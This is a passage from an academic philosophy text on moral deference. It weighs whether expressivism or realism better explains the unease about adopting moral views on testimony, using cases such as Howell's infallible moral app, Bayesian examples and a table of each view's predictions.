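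Lee and colleagues discuss advisers who are peers, that is, people no more and no less reliable than oneself. With better advisers, it is hard to keep the two uses of testimony apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Peter is 80% confident that a candidate is not sexist, and that he thinks a certain housemate gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether or not the man in question is sexist. She tells him that the man is sexist. By Bayes' theorem, his confidence that she is right should now be:

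(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

He should suspend judgment. But if he thinks she is right 90% of the time, the result is different:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

He should now think it more likely than not that the man is sexist, although he began by thinking the opposite and has heard only her verdict. If testimony can lower his confidence in one answer, a good enough adviser can lower it so far that he comes to favor the other. An expressivist who wants him to stop at 50% would have to say that he should ignore part of what he knows about her reliability.

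Reliability may not be all that matters in an adviser, however. Lee and colleagues compare Sally, who thinks eating meat is wrong and never eats it, with Bertie, who says the same but eats mostly steak and invests in factory farms. Even if the two are equally reliable and honest, Lee and colleagues think Sally's opinion should carry more weight with us, though they report that one referee disagreed. There seems to be no such difference with the restaurant bill, where Bertie's arithmetic is as good as anyone's.

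Expressivists can readily explain why Bertie's testimony seems suspect. If thinking that meat is wrong involves planning not to eat it, Bertie doesn't really think so, and he has no such judgment for us to take into account. But this doesn't explain why Lee and colleagues also find testimony suspect when it comes from someone who feels some reluctance to eat meat and always gives in to temptation. They tentatively suggest that people who discuss moral questions aim to act rightly together as well as to agree, and that changing one's mind because of Bertie doesn't further that aim. Realists could accept this suggestion as well. The aim of acting rightly together also seems to matter less when the person asking mainly wants to avoid doing wrong himself. If Peter had good reason to think that a housemate could recognise sexism, it would be strange for him to ignore her warning because she didn't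 always live up to her own standards.

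## Whether expressivism can explain both the unease and justified deference

Expressivists who can explain why Peter should take the women's word face a new problem with the tourist who takes Ruth's. They have accepted that some people are better moral judges than others, which was supposed to be the very thing that left realists unable to explain the unease. Set out in full, the trade-off that Sliwa pointed out becomes a dilemma for quasi-realists:

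1. Either quasi-realists can account for moral truth, moral knowledge and differences in how reliable people's moral judgments are, or they can't.
2. If they can, they should expect pure moral deference to seem as ordinary as realists should expect it to seem.
3. So if they can, the unease doesn't favour their view over realism.
4. If they can't, they can't explain why deferring is sometimes sensible.
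5. This failure would count against their view at least as much as an explanation of the unease would count in its favour.
6. So quasi-realists gain no overall advantage from the way people react to moral deference.

Premise 5 would be doubtful if sensible deference were rare, but Sliwa gives everyday examples. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's parents, who are less wealthy than Tom's, have offered less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for more. They may know that his parents would happily pay and still be unsure whether they ought to ask, so they consult a friend whose judgment they trust. In another example, Susan's friends keep playing pranks on a new girl in her class and call it teasing. Susan can't tell whether it is bullying, so she asks someone else. An adviser may be free of the bias that affects the person asking,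 or may be better at drawing moral distinctions, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. An expressivist who denied that anyone could be a better moral judge would have to say that Tom, Sara and Susan are confused about what they are doing.

It would also be hard for a quasi-realist to accept moral truth without comparing how much of it different people get right. Suppose she thinks that slavery and cruelty to animals are both wrong. Ruth agrees about both, and Ruth's brother agrees only about slavery. In the quasi-realist's view, Ruth has got more right than her brother. Anyone with moral opinions will make comparisons like this, and they are a first step towards thinking that some people are more reliable than others.

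Premise 2 is easier to resist. Realists expect deference to seem ordinary because some people know more than others, which gives the rest of us a reason to trust them. Quasi-realists can accept that reason and still expect deference to be difficult. Similarly, someone with an early flight has a good reason to fall asleep at nine but usually can't. If a moral judgment is a desire-like state that is hard to acquire on someone's word, deference may seem odd even when there is good reason for it.

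So premise 2 is true only if nothing else in the quasi-realist's view of moral judgment makes deference seem odd. To keep their advantage, quasi-realists have to find something else in that view that makes deference seem odd but leaves Tom and Sara's request sensible, and that realists can't use equally well.

### What uneasy people would have to notice

Whatever makes pure moral deference seem odd must also affect people who have never heard of expressivism. Hyun's dilemma for the No-Truth Account applies to every deference-critical theory, meaning any anti-realist theory that, if true, would mean pure moral deference is flawed in some respect, for instance because it is pointless or irrational. If everyone who feels the unease believes such a theory, realists can explain the unease by that belief. If some of them don't, anti-realists have no good explanation, because a good one must cover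 everyone who feels the unease, and people can't recognise a flaw implied only by a theory they don't believe.

Anti-realists gain nothing if we relax the requirement that an explanation cover everyone who feels the unease. Suppose that 40 out of 100 uneasy people believe a deference-critical theory. Their belief explains their unease whether the theory is true or false, so realists can explain it just as well. The unease of the other 60 remains unexplained. Neither group gives us a reason to prefer anti-realism, whatever the true proportions are.

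Hyun's argument works less well against the explanation from moral sentiments. He says that if Bert has no idea that Alice is racist, her racism is unlikely to explain why he dislikes her. But suppose her racism makes her curt with some of his friends, and he dislikes her for being curt. Then her racism does explain his dislike, even though he doesn't know about it. Similarly, someone listening to the tourist might notice that he seems unmoved by boxing, or reflect that she has never known anyone to pick up a moral view this way. A realist could notice these things too, since doing so doesn't require believing that moral judgments are feelings.

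However, a realist who hears the tourist call boxing wrong, and sees him give up his ticket, may well think that he has formed the judgment. In that case, she finds it odd that he has a moral view without the usual feeling. This explanation of her unease requires only that she expects moral views and feelings to go together. So it survives Hyun's dilemma, but it no longer depends on a moral judgment being a feeling.

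### A verdict without the feeling

An expressivist might therefore say that moral deference is possible but leaves a person's feelings at odds with the verdict he has accepted. Tom and Sara could have good reason to accept their friend's verdict, and the mismatch would explain why such deference can seem odd. Fletcher describes such a mismatch on behalf of realists who think moral judgments are beliefs about which feelings are fitting.

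The simplest kind of sentiment expressivist can't say the same, because on her view the tourist hasn't accepted the verdict until he disapproves of boxing, and by then he has the feeling. He might still enjoy boxing, but people often have mixed feelings about things they enjoy.

Gibbard's earlier theory works better. The tourist could accept, on Ruth's word, norms that call for guilt and resentment about watching boxing, and then find that he feels no resentment towards the people in the stadium. An expressivist who thinks moral judgments are plans to feel anger could give a similar account. The tourist might adopt the plan and be unable to carry it out, just as a man can resolve to be cheerful at a party and fail. On either account, he can have a good reason to accept the verdict, and his lack of feeling can still seem odd.

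This is probably the expressivist's best answer to the dilemma, but a realist-sentimentalist can give the same answer by saying that the tourist *believes that guilt is fitting* rather than that he *accepts norms that call for guilt*. A quasi-realist accepts both descriptions because she thinks expressivists are entitled to talk like realists, so she can hardly claim that only expressivism can explain the tourist's state of mind.

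The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks, because people often want a moral verdict before they act, when it mainly requires them to decide what to do. The tourist went back to his hotel, so he has done nothing he should feel guilty about. Tom and Sara haven't asked for the money yet, and if their friend says that asking would be unfair, they can choose not to.

In one of Wodak's cases, the person deferring feels hardly anything and deference still seems fine. A spy who has broken into a villain's laboratory finds a message from Pablo, a highly reliable informant. It says there is a big red button in the next room, that pushing it will be hard, and that morally the spy must push it. The spy does so and saves the day. Wodak thinks the spy had a moral reason to push the button and deserves praise, and that he would have had less moral reason if the message had only described the button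 and the difficulty. The message didn't mention what the button was for, so the spy needn't have felt anything about it. Pablo presumably knew what it did, so the deference was impure. But if a missing feeling were enough to make deference seem odd, the spy's deference should seem odd too.

### More feeling, more unease

Perhaps deference seems odder the more feeling a moral judgment involves. Fletcher uses the connection between judgment and feeling to explain why deference is odd about morality but not about the meanings of words. An expressivist could extend the idea to differences within morality. Hardly anyone feels strongly about how two families should divide the cost of a wedding, so consulting a friend about it seems fine. Executions arouse strong feelings, and changing one's mind about them on a friend's word seems strange. This proposal doesn't require expressivists to deny that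 some people are better judges than others.

Sliwa's examples give it mixed support. Sam sees a child drowning in a lake. Saving the child would ruin his expensive new suit and he can't decide what to do, so he phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. Sam's call is much more disturbing than Tom and Sara's question, as we would expect if strong feelings made the difference. But bullying arouses strong feelings too, and Susan seems to do nothing wrong by asking a friend about it.

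A better explanation is that Sam should already know the answer. Sliwa attributes the trouble in cases like his partly to moral ignorance, rather than to the testimony. Sam would be just as disturbing if he had stood on the shore for ten minutes and worked out for himself that a child matters more than a suit. Susan's question is hard, so having to ask it doesn't reflect badly on her.

A proper test of the proposal would vary how much feeling a question arouses while keeping its difficulty and stakes the same. For example, people could read about the same harm either with the victim's name and photograph or as an entry in a table of figures. It isn't obvious which result an expressivist should expect. The photograph makes the judgment more emotional, so on the present proposal deferring should seem odder. But it also gives readers something to respond to, and on Fletcher's account feelings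 are easier to form when people know what they are responding to. An expressivist therefore has to say whether the unease comes from how much feeling a judgment involves or from how hard that feeling is to acquire.

Even if the degrees turned out as expected, the result would support a connection between moral judgment and feeling, which many realists accept.

### A norm against deferring

Expressivists could also explain the unease without appealing to the nature of moral judgment. Fletcher notes that non-cognitivists can give a moral explanation of what is wrong with deference. They could say, for instance, that people think adults should work out moral questions for themselves, and disapprove of those who don't. This norm can allow exceptions for children, drunk people and emergencies, and for someone like Peter who knows that he has a blind spot. The explanation also avoids Hyun's dilemma,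 since people can disapprove of deferring without having a theory of moral judgment.

Fletcher doubts that the most popular norm of this kind, that people should seek moral understanding, can explain why pure moral deference is so rare. People would have to know, at least implicitly, that deference gets in the way of understanding and of morally worthy action, and care enough about both to avoid deferring. He finds it implausible that enough people do. But people can follow a norm without knowing its purpose. Children learn not to copy each other's homework long before they can explain what homework is for, and adults could similarly have learned that they are supposed to have their own moral opinions.

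An expressivist who relies on such a norm can explain both the unease and the exceptions. But realists can accept the norm too, so the explanation is not evidence for expressivism, although expressivists can still hold their view on other grounds.

### Predictions case by case

The table compares what we should expect on each view without further assumptions. "Ordinary" means that deferring should seem fine as long as the person has good reason to think the adviser is a better judge. Quasi-realism is an account of what expressivists are entitled to say, so it can be combined with either the view that moral judgments are sentiments or the view that they are plans. The last column gives the reactions philosophers have reported.

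| Case | Sentiment expressivism | Plan expressivism | Quasi-realism | Realism | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure: adopting a friend's view about eating meat | Odd, because the feeling is hard to form | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | Odd to many |
| Impaired: a drunk man accepts that he should apologise | Odd, unless his friend's distress makes guilt easy to feel | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | Mostly fine |
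| Child: Cynthia accepts that stealing the toy was wrong | Odd, unless the scolding makes her feel guilty | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | Fine |
| Bare verdict: "my cousin did something immoral" | Odd, because there is no known act to respond to | Ordinary, though there is no known act to plan against | Ordinary | Ordinary | Odd to Fletcher, but people often believe such reports |
| Change of mind: coming to condemn the death penalty | Very odd, because existing feelings resist | Ordinary, though other plans may have to change | Ordinary | Ordinary | Odd to many |

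The columns for quasi-realism and realism are identical, as premise 2 of the quasi-realist's dilemma implies. Plan expressivists make almost the same predictions, so plan expressivism, which best explains how Peter can defer, doesn't explain why the tourist shouldn't. Only sentiment expressivists expect the oddness in the first and last rows, and they need extra assumptions to explain why the drunk man and the child seem fine.

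Combining sentiment expressivism with quasi-realism might give the right answer in every case. On the combined view, a missing feeling would seem odd unless the person had an obvious reason to defer. The drunk man has one, since he knows he is drunk, and so does a four-year-old whose father is speaking. The person who adopts a friend's view about meat has no such reason.

Howell's moral app is a problem for this view. The imagined app is reliable, so its user has an obvious reason to defer to it, yet Howell remains uneasy. If an obvious reason to defer makes up for a missing feeling, the app shouldn't trouble him, and if it doesn't, the drunk man's deference should trouble us. One could reply that the drunk man can judge for himself in the morning and Cynthia will grow up, whereas someone with the app may never think about morality again. That distinction is sensible, but it concerns how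 long people defer and has little to do with how hard feelings are to form.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two steps, losing confidence in an old judgment and forming a new one. If we divide the last row into these steps, sentiment expressivists make a more distinctive prediction. Suppose one woman thinks the death penalty is permissible and becomes unsure when a trusted friend calls it wrong. Another starts out unsure and comes to condemn it on the same friend's word. If moral judgments are feelings, and it is easier to lose confidence in a feeling than to acquire a new one, the second woman should seem much odder than the first. Realists who see no connection between moral judgment and feeling have no obvious reason to expect this difference. If people did react this way, it would be evidence against that kind of realism, though realist-sentimentalists could explain it as easily as expressivists.

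## The objection that the unease is a moral norm open to every metaethical view

People may feel uneasy about moral deference simply because they disapprove of it, much as they disapprove of copying homework. If so, it isn't obvious why a theory of what moral judgments are should have to explain the unease. Blanchard relies on this thought when he charges that the argument against realism uses "inappropriate" ambiguously. He argues that realists are committed only to moral deference being *epistemically* acceptable, meaning acceptable as a way to acquire true and well-supported beliefs. If deference seems wrong in some other way, realists have made no false prediction.

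Blanchard begins with Eleazar, an Orthodox Jew who wonders whether two foods have the same status under Jewish dietary law. He could work it out, but he asks Esther, whom he considers reliable about such things, and believes her when she says both are kosher. In a second case, Eleazar wonders whether men and women have equal moral status. He could work this out too, but he again asks Esther and believes her. He seems to have done something inappropriate only in the second case.

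In a note, Blanchard concedes that such pairs can mislead. The equal status of men and women ought to be obvious, and deferring about anything obvious is odd. Questions like whether to eat meat have a different drawback, because experts disagree about them, and disagreement makes deference doubtful in any subject. For the sake of argument, he grants that the moral subject matter adds some oddness of its own. The argument he attacks then has a simple form:

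1. If moral realism is true, nothing is inappropriate about moral deference as such.
2. Something is inappropriate about moral deference as such.
3. So this counts against moral realism.

He finds the same form in Hills's challenge to cognitivism. He also adapts a challenge to moral objectivity from Julia Driver. It has a different structure, because it compares moral deference with aesthetic deference, but he thinks it fails for the same reason.

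### Two senses of "inappropriate"

Watching a person day and night is an appropriate way to learn everything he does, but it is normally also an indefensible invasion of his privacy. Conversely, if acquiring a false belief would save someone's life, you have a good moral reason to acquire it, although believing falsehoods on purpose is epistemically bad.

Blanchard uses this distinction to diagnose a bad argument against evidentialism, the view that people should believe only what their evidence supports. The argument is that evidentialists think it inappropriate to believe something for purely practical reasons, but sometimes it isn't inappropriate, as when the belief would save a life, so evidentialism is false. This fails because evidentialists mean that such beliefs are *epistemically* inappropriate, and the example shows only that they can be *morally* acceptable. Using "inappropriate"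 in a single sense throughout would repair the argument only if evidentialism were a doctrine about morality, or if saving a life were a good epistemic reason for a belief.

According to Blanchard, the argument against realism goes wrong in the same way. We expect realists to approve of deference because they think that moral facts don't depend on our attitudes, that ordinary statements can express these facts, that some people are more reliable about them than others, and that we understand them better over time. These claims bear on whether deference can give us true beliefs, but have little to do with whether deferring is an admirable way to live. So premise 1 is plausible only if "inappropriate" means epistemically inappropriate, and the argument is valid only if premise 2 uses the word in the same sense.

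Blanchard thinks that theories of morality have implications for some moral questions. Nihilists, who think that nothing is right or wrong, must reject all moral claims, including the claim that people ought to think for themselves. They can still point out that most people believe this claim, which may be enough to explain why those people feel uneasy about deferring. But nihilists can't accept the claim themselves, so a norm against deferring is not quite open to every metaethical view.

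### Whether the fault is epistemic

Blanchard gives three reasons for thinking that whatever is wrong with moral deference is not epistemic. One is that someone who only wants to know the moral truth seems to have no reason to avoid reliable testimony. "Matzo is unleavened" and "Stealing is wrong" both stay true when one person tells them to another. If the speaker is justified in believing a moral claim, its moral content doesn't seem to stop the listener from being justified too. Blanchard quotes Driver as saying that philosophers have reached a consensus that testimony can pass on moral knowledge.

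In line with this consensus, McShane claims that moral and non-moral testimony don't differ in principle in how they support beliefs, though good moral advisers may be harder to find in practice. Howell doubts that even this difference is large. We can check a moral adviser's record on questions we are able to judge and then trust the adviser on others, although people often say that we can't check it without already knowing the answers. We also accept scientists' credentials on other people's word, and we follow directions from strangers whose reliability we have never checked. High stakes don't make moral questions special either, since it matters far less whether burping at the table is wrong than whether the rivets in an aeroplane's wing will hold.

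Lee and colleagues explore a view outside this consensus, that moral testimony can lower our confidence but is never first-order evidence (evidence about the moral question itself) for a moral judgment. If this view is right, moral deference has an epistemic fault, and realists need to explain why a reliable adviser's word isn't evidence.

Blanchard's second reason is that we react to moral deference differently from how we react to a lack of knowledge. In a case of the kind Edmund Gettier made famous, a woman reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is true and seems justified, but most philosophers say that she doesn't *know* what time it is, because she was right by luck. We don't think less of her for this. When we hear that Eleazar asked Esther whether women are men's equals, we may well think less of him, but we aren't struck by any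 gap in his evidence.

This comparison is useful, but the case of Eleazar exaggerates the difference. We think less of him partly because he had to ask at all, which is the flaw Blanchard admitted. Someone who asks a friend about the death penalty looks much less blameworthy, and it is harder to tell whether we are criticizing her character or how well she supports her opinions. People do sometimes criticize the support for an opinion, as when they ask, "But how would *he* know?"

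The third reason is that the best explanations of the fault appeal to moral or practical values. Philosophers have suggested that people who defer lack moral understanding, virtue or authenticity. Blanchard points out that defenders of understanding value it for moral and practical reasons, for instance because people need it to handle new situations, even though it may look like an epistemic good. He thinks a demand for understanding would trouble realists only if it arose from the nature of moral belief in a way that realism left unexplained.

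Hills's proposal about "uliefs" comes close to making such a demand, since it holds that moral judgments aim at understanding. But uliefs represent the world and can be true, so a realist could accept them. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a plainly epistemic explanation, which Blanchard doesn't discuss, by comparing moral deference to deferring to an equal. Realists can accept this explanation too, if moral expertise is rare or hard to recognise. So Blanchard doesn't need all three of his reasons to succeed, because even if the fault is epistemic, it counts against realism only if realists can't explain it.

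### An adviser that is never wrong

Howell's moral app can help to separate epistemic faults from others. Howell supposes only that we know it to be reliable, but we can go further and suppose that it is never wrong and that its users know this. Suppose a user thinks there is a probability *p* that some action is wrong, where *p* is greater than zero, and the app's answer is "wrong". The app always gives this answer when an action is wrong and never when it isn't, so by Bayes' theorem the user's new probability should be:

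(*p* × 1) / (*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0) = 1

However doubtful she was before, she should now be certain, because no evidence could be better. It is hard to see how the app's answer could fail to be evidence about the moral question itself, yet the view that Lee and colleagues explore would imply that it isn't. A defender of that view would have to say that a perfectly accurate moral adviser is impossible, or that moral judgments aren't the kind of state that such evidence supports. Expressivists might be tempted by the second answer, but it would be a problem for quasi-realists who want to speak of moral knowledge.

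The stipulation also removes worries about dishonesty, which Howell thinks were a distraction anyway. If a brain scanner could reveal what an adviser really believed, the adviser couldn't deceive us, but adopting the adviser's moral beliefs would still seem problematic.

Howell imagines a user called Gary, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own intuitions. Gary lacks the patience and skill for moral theory, and fears that studying it would leave him with sophisticated arguments for a mistaken view. So he asks the app about every moral question he meets and does what it recommends. Someone might object that Gary is neglecting his job as a moral agent. He can reply that he never agreed to the job of working out hard moral questions, and that the responsible thing for an incompetent person to do is delegate it. Howell finds Gary thoughtful and responsible, but thinks something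 is still wrong with him. Howell adds in a note that Gary can't delegate everything, because he has to recognise a moral question before he can ask the app about it, and whether to defer is arguably a moral question too.

If we still feel uneasy about Gary when the app is perfect, several explanations of the unease are incomplete at best. Gary isn't relying on an equal, since the app is far more reliable than he is, and he has no difficulty finding an expert. The anti-realist's simplest explanations don't apply either, because we have assumed that there are moral truths and that Gary can learn them. This supports Blanchard, since our unease doesn't seem to be a worry that Gary's beliefs are false or badly supported.

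It doesn't follow that our objection to Gary is moral, because Fletcher's explanation from moral sentiments is also compatible with the stipulation. An infallible app can make Gary certain that an action is wrong, but reading the word "wrong" on a screen may not change his feelings.

Another of Howell's distinctions helps a little in choosing between the two. A person can defer in belief, or can merely act as though the adviser were right. A man with poor taste may wear the shirt his wife picks out without forming any opinion about how it looks. Howell thinks this is fine when the question is about clothes, but that there is something wrong with it when the question is moral. Suppose Gary follows the app's instructions and forms no moral opinions. He then has no judgment that his feelings could fail to match, and he hasn't tried to acquire a feeling on the app's word. If he still seems to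 be going wrong, a norm that people should work out moral questions for themselves explains why, but the difficulty of forming moral feelings doesn't. This is some evidence that at least part of the unease comes from a norm, though it rests on the reactions of Howell and of readers who agree.

### Whether anyone can accept the stipulation

People who read about a perfect moral app may not really imagine one. A visitor to a glass-floored tower can know the floor will hold and still hesitate to step on it. Likewise, a reader told that the app is never wrong may still react to it as she would to any company's claim to have solved ethics.

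Mark Heller put a similar suggestion to Howell about a person who defers to a moral expert without knowing that others disagree with the expert. Heller thought we may distrust this person's belief because *we* know about the disagreement and couldn't tell who the experts were. Howell replied that this might explain our everyday reactions, but not why the deference still seems problematic when we stipulate that the adviser is an expert. Howell assumes here that people can adjust their reactions to a stipulation, which Heller's suggestion puts in doubt.

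The comparison with a map app adds to the problem, because Howell compares a familiar tool with an imaginary one. A fairer comparison would be with an infallible app for a difficult factual question, such as which bridges will collapse in the next ten years. If people were just as uneasy about relying on that app, the cause would probably be disbelief in the apps' infallibility. Even if only the moral app made them uneasy, they might just find its infallibility harder to believe, since we can check predictions about bridges against later collapses, but no later event would show in the same way that the moral app had been right about abortion.

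Howell's case of the man with moral amnesia, who discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, partly avoids this problem because it involves no extraordinary adviser. It would be far-fetched for him to fear that his past self was manipulating him, and most reasons to doubt his past self's competence would also be reasons to doubt his own. Yet his deference still seems problematic. One could object that people's views improve with age, so he has some reason to prefer a fresh look. But the same consideration would favour deferring if he had learned that he *will* think abortion wrong in ten years, and Howell thinks this would be problematic too.

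An emotivist could reject the stipulation. If moral judgments can't be true, the phrase "an app that is never wrong about morality" describes nothing, and people might balk at it because they sense this. Quasi-realists can't give this reply. For a minimalist about truth, a perfect app is one that calls stealing wrong if and only if stealing is wrong, and so on for every other moral question, and nothing in expressivism prevents someone from imagining such an app.

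### A psychological oddity

Blanchard divides faults into epistemic and non-epistemic ones, and gives moral and practical faults as examples of the second kind. Fletcher complains that philosophers who look for the problem either in acquiring moral knowledge or in acting on it have overlooked the odd psychology of the person who defers. He deliberately leaves open whether the problem is epistemic, moral, rational or of some other kind. The tourist who condemns boxing because Ruth told him to may not have broken any rule of evidence or morals. He may just be in a state of mind that people rarely get into by deferring to someone.

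An oddity of this sort can matter to metaethics even though it isn't epistemic, which Blanchard's scheme doesn't allow. Blanchard describes realism as a thesis about the metaphysics, epistemology and semantics of morality, but a theory of moral judgment is also about psychology. If moral judgments are feelings, we should expect them to come and go as feelings do. We may well learn from a theory of fear whether people can become afraid on request, even though it won't settle whether cowardice is a vice. So metaethical theories can predict which states of mind are hard to acquire, though Blanchard is right that they needn't predict which practices are morally wrong.

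The argument against realism can also start from the psychological fact that deference *seems* inappropriate, rather than from the claim that it is. Blanchard's charge of equivocation then no longer applies directly, but his suggestion that people hold a moral norm still weakens the argument. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the unease would have a probability of 0.6 if non-cognitivism were true and 0.2 if realism were true. Now suppose that on either view there is also an independent 50% chance that people hold a norm against deferring, which would be enough by itself to make them uneasy. They avoid the unease only if both causes are absent, so:

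P(unease | non-cognitivism) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

P(unease | realism) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 4/3. Someone who began with odds of 1:2 on non-cognitivism should move to 2:3 instead of 3:2. If we discovered that people hold the norm, the ratio would fall to 1, because they would be uneasy whichever theory was true. Realists therefore have good reason to look for independent evidence of the norm.

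### Why people would hold the norm

The objection assumes that people are equally likely to hold the norm whichever metaethical theory is true, which an expressivist might deny. She could say that moral judgments serve to guide what people do and how they feel about each other. Judgments adopted on someone else's word do this badly, because the feelings behind them are weak or missing, so communities teach their members to form their own. On this account, the nature of moral judgment explains why people hold the norm that gives rise to the unease.

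Realists can give a similar explanation. If moral judgments are beliefs, people also need motives and feelings to act on them, and Howell thinks testimony is unlikely to supply these. A person can learn that she ought to give away much of her money and still have no inclination to do it. A community that wanted its members to behave well would have reason to discourage them from relying on testimony for their moral views.

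Howell notes that his claim seems to presuppose that people can make moral judgments without being motivated by them. Some views that posit a weaker link between judgment and motivation would allow a similar point, but the simplest expressivism does not. On that view, someone who has really adopted Ruth's judgment about boxing already has the attitude that would move him, so the community would have less to fear from successful deference. If anything, realists have the more natural account of why people would adopt the norm.

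Expressivists can still accept the norm. On their view, saying that people shouldn't take their moral opinions from others expresses disapproval of doing so, or a plan not to do it. This is a moral attitude towards a way of acquiring moral attitudes. An expressivist can have it for the same reasons as anyone else, and can think that people who lack it are mistaken. Having learned it from her parents wouldn't make it incoherent, because she can later come to see the point of it for herself.

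But this norm competes with others. In *Moral Deference*, Enoch argues that we are morally obliged to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal, so deferring to an expert is sometimes required and even admirable. A perfect app would eliminate the risk of choosing the wrong action. If Gary knows he often misjudges what he owes other people, and refuses to consult the app because he wants his opinions to be his own, those people could reasonably complain that he is putting his character ahead of their interests. Howell can agree with them, because he holds that Gary may be right to use the app even though it would be better if he didn't need it.

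## Explanations that do not depend on expressivism

If people disapprove of Gary for taking his moral opinions from an app, they presumably think he is missing or neglecting something. Realists have suggested several things this could be, while some philosophers deny that anything is wrong with moral deference in particular. To compete with expressivism, these accounts have to explain why pure moral deference is rare, why views held only on someone's word seem half-hearted, and why deference often seems harmless, as in the cases of Cynthia, the drunk man, Peter, and Tom and Sara.

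### Understanding and acting for the right reasons

The most popular suggestion is that people who defer lack moral understanding. Howell sets out Hills's account, which treats moral understanding as a group of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also infer the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, in this case and in similar ones. Suppose a person learns from an app that it is wrong to hurt animals that can't reason. She may still not know whether it is wrong to hurt animals that have no conception of themselves, because she doesn't know why the inability to reason makes no difference.

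People also lack understanding of most facts they take on trust, so we need to know why this lack matters more in morality. Nickel, Hills and McGrath answer that it affects the worth of what people do. On their view, an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A man who visits a sick friend because the friend is lonely acts for such a reason, but a man who goes only because his sister told him it was right doesn't. There is no similar ideal for walking to a stadium.

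Howell objects that a person can learn something from an adviser without acting because the adviser said it. For example, Bobby and Sally both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally does it because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally acts for the right reason. Sliwa (2016) supports a similar conclusion in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, arguing that moral worth requires knowing that the action is right, which people can know from testimony. McGrath could reply that the wrongness of lying isn't what makes lying wrong, so something is still missing if Sally gives no thought to the people she would deceive.

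A more serious difficulty is that the unease often doesn't depend on whether the person has understanding. Howell's Sam has written one dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it, and he can explain any verdict from either side. When he has to decide whether to kill a healthy man whose organs would save five others, he asks an app which theory is true. If the answer is correct, Sam understands his verdict as well as anyone could, but his deference still seems wrong. Howell contrasts him with Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings. She seems admirable even though she can't explain her actions and so lacks understanding.

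Hazlett, in *Towards Social Accounts of Testimonial Asymmetries*, describes a soldier who believes that soldiers should always obey orders. When she is ordered to join a massacre, she is too repelled to do it. She may know that taking part would be wrong without understanding why, and nobody thinks she should have withheld judgment until she understood. Fileva makes the same point about philosophers, who trust their intuitions about runaway trolleys even though they have struggled for decades to explain those intuitions. People seem to mind a lack of understanding much less when they make a moral judgment themselves than when they defer to someone else.

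In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira try to hold understanding constant. They imagine someone facing a moral decision who knows that a neurosurgeon will erase her memory of how she made it. She will end up without understanding whether or not she defers, yet they still find her deference suspicious. This counts against the idea that people should build up a store of understanding, but not against McGrath's version. If the woman thinks the question through, she can understand her reasons when she acts, which is when moral worth requires it.

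Advisers can also pass on reasons. Sliwa points out that I can tell you that what you are about to do is wrong because it is cruel, and you can accept both the verdict and the explanation on my word. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, regard such cases as an important test. If relying on testimony about moral reasons still seemed odder than relying on testimony about other things, that would strongly support the view that testimony has a different role in morality. This result would also be a problem for Hills, unless she could show that people who accept a reason on trust haven't really grasped it.

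### Virtue

Howell thinks the trouble with pure moral deference lies in the character of the person who defers. A generous person gives reliably, wants to give, feels good about it and believes she should, and these traits support one another. Someone who gets this belief from an adviser may lack the other traits, just as a person can learn from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and have no desire to hear it.

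Howell finds possible faults before, during and after the deference. Someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad probably lacks the feelings about suffering that most people have. When he acts on the answer, his action doesn't come from any kindness he may have. Later, because he can't connect the belief with his other moral beliefs, he may not notice when they conflict, and others may find his praise and blame unpredictable.

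Howell's account explains half-heartedness about as well as Fletcher's does, and in much the same way, since on both accounts testimony rarely brings the usual feelings with it. But Howell needs to assume only that good people have certain feelings as well as certain beliefs, which hardly any realist would deny.

Hazlett objects that failing to make someone virtuous isn't the same as preventing her from becoming so. Sleeping and playing cribbage don't improve anyone's character, and they aren't bad. A woman who accepts on trust that she should give more can work on her feelings afterwards, and if she never does, the fault lies in that neglect, not in the belief. Hazlett adds that evidence of something bad needn't itself be bad, as with the historical records of an atrocity. This is a good reply to the claim that deferring is wrong because it reveals a flaw. It is less effective against someone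 who only wants to explain the unease, because people worry about signs of bad things even when the signs themselves are harmless, as when a friend who has been ill coughs.

### Authenticity

Andreas Mogensen and Knut Skarsaune think the problem is that the views of people who defer aren't really their own. According to Fileva, Mogensen proposes that moral judgments based on testimony are inauthentic. Skarsaune is more concerned with how people deal with each other. When we act on our own moral judgments, other people get to know us. If a friend forgives you because her adviser said she should, you learn little about what she thinks of you.

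Davia and Palmira tentatively accept a related principle, that deference is more suspicious the more central a subject is to a person's sense of identity. This would explain why deferring about God or politics also seems odd but deferring about the location of Tartu doesn't. It may also explain why people mind deference about the death penalty more than about who pays for a wedding.

Fileva objects that authenticity matters only once a person has met the demands of morality. If deferring made people more likely to get moral questions right, authenticity wouldn't be a good enough reason to refuse. That seems correct, but Fileva also notes that Mogensen is asking what causes the unease, not whether people ought to defer, and people could value authenticity more than they should. Mogensen's account has more difficulty explaining Howell's man with moral amnesia. If he adopts his former view of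 abortion, he defers only to himself, yet Howell finds this problematic too. Mogensen could answer that a view the man has entirely forgotten is no longer part of who he is.

### Social goods and fair play

Hazlett suggests that deference is bad for society, whatever it does to the person who defers. He imagines a society whose members settle moral, aesthetic and religious questions the way we settle who won the 1994 World Cup, by asking someone who knows. Nobody there disagrees with the recognised experts. When two people disagree, they argue about who the experts are or what the experts think, never about whether a war is just. The society therefore has less diversity of opinion than ours and less discussion of moral questions.

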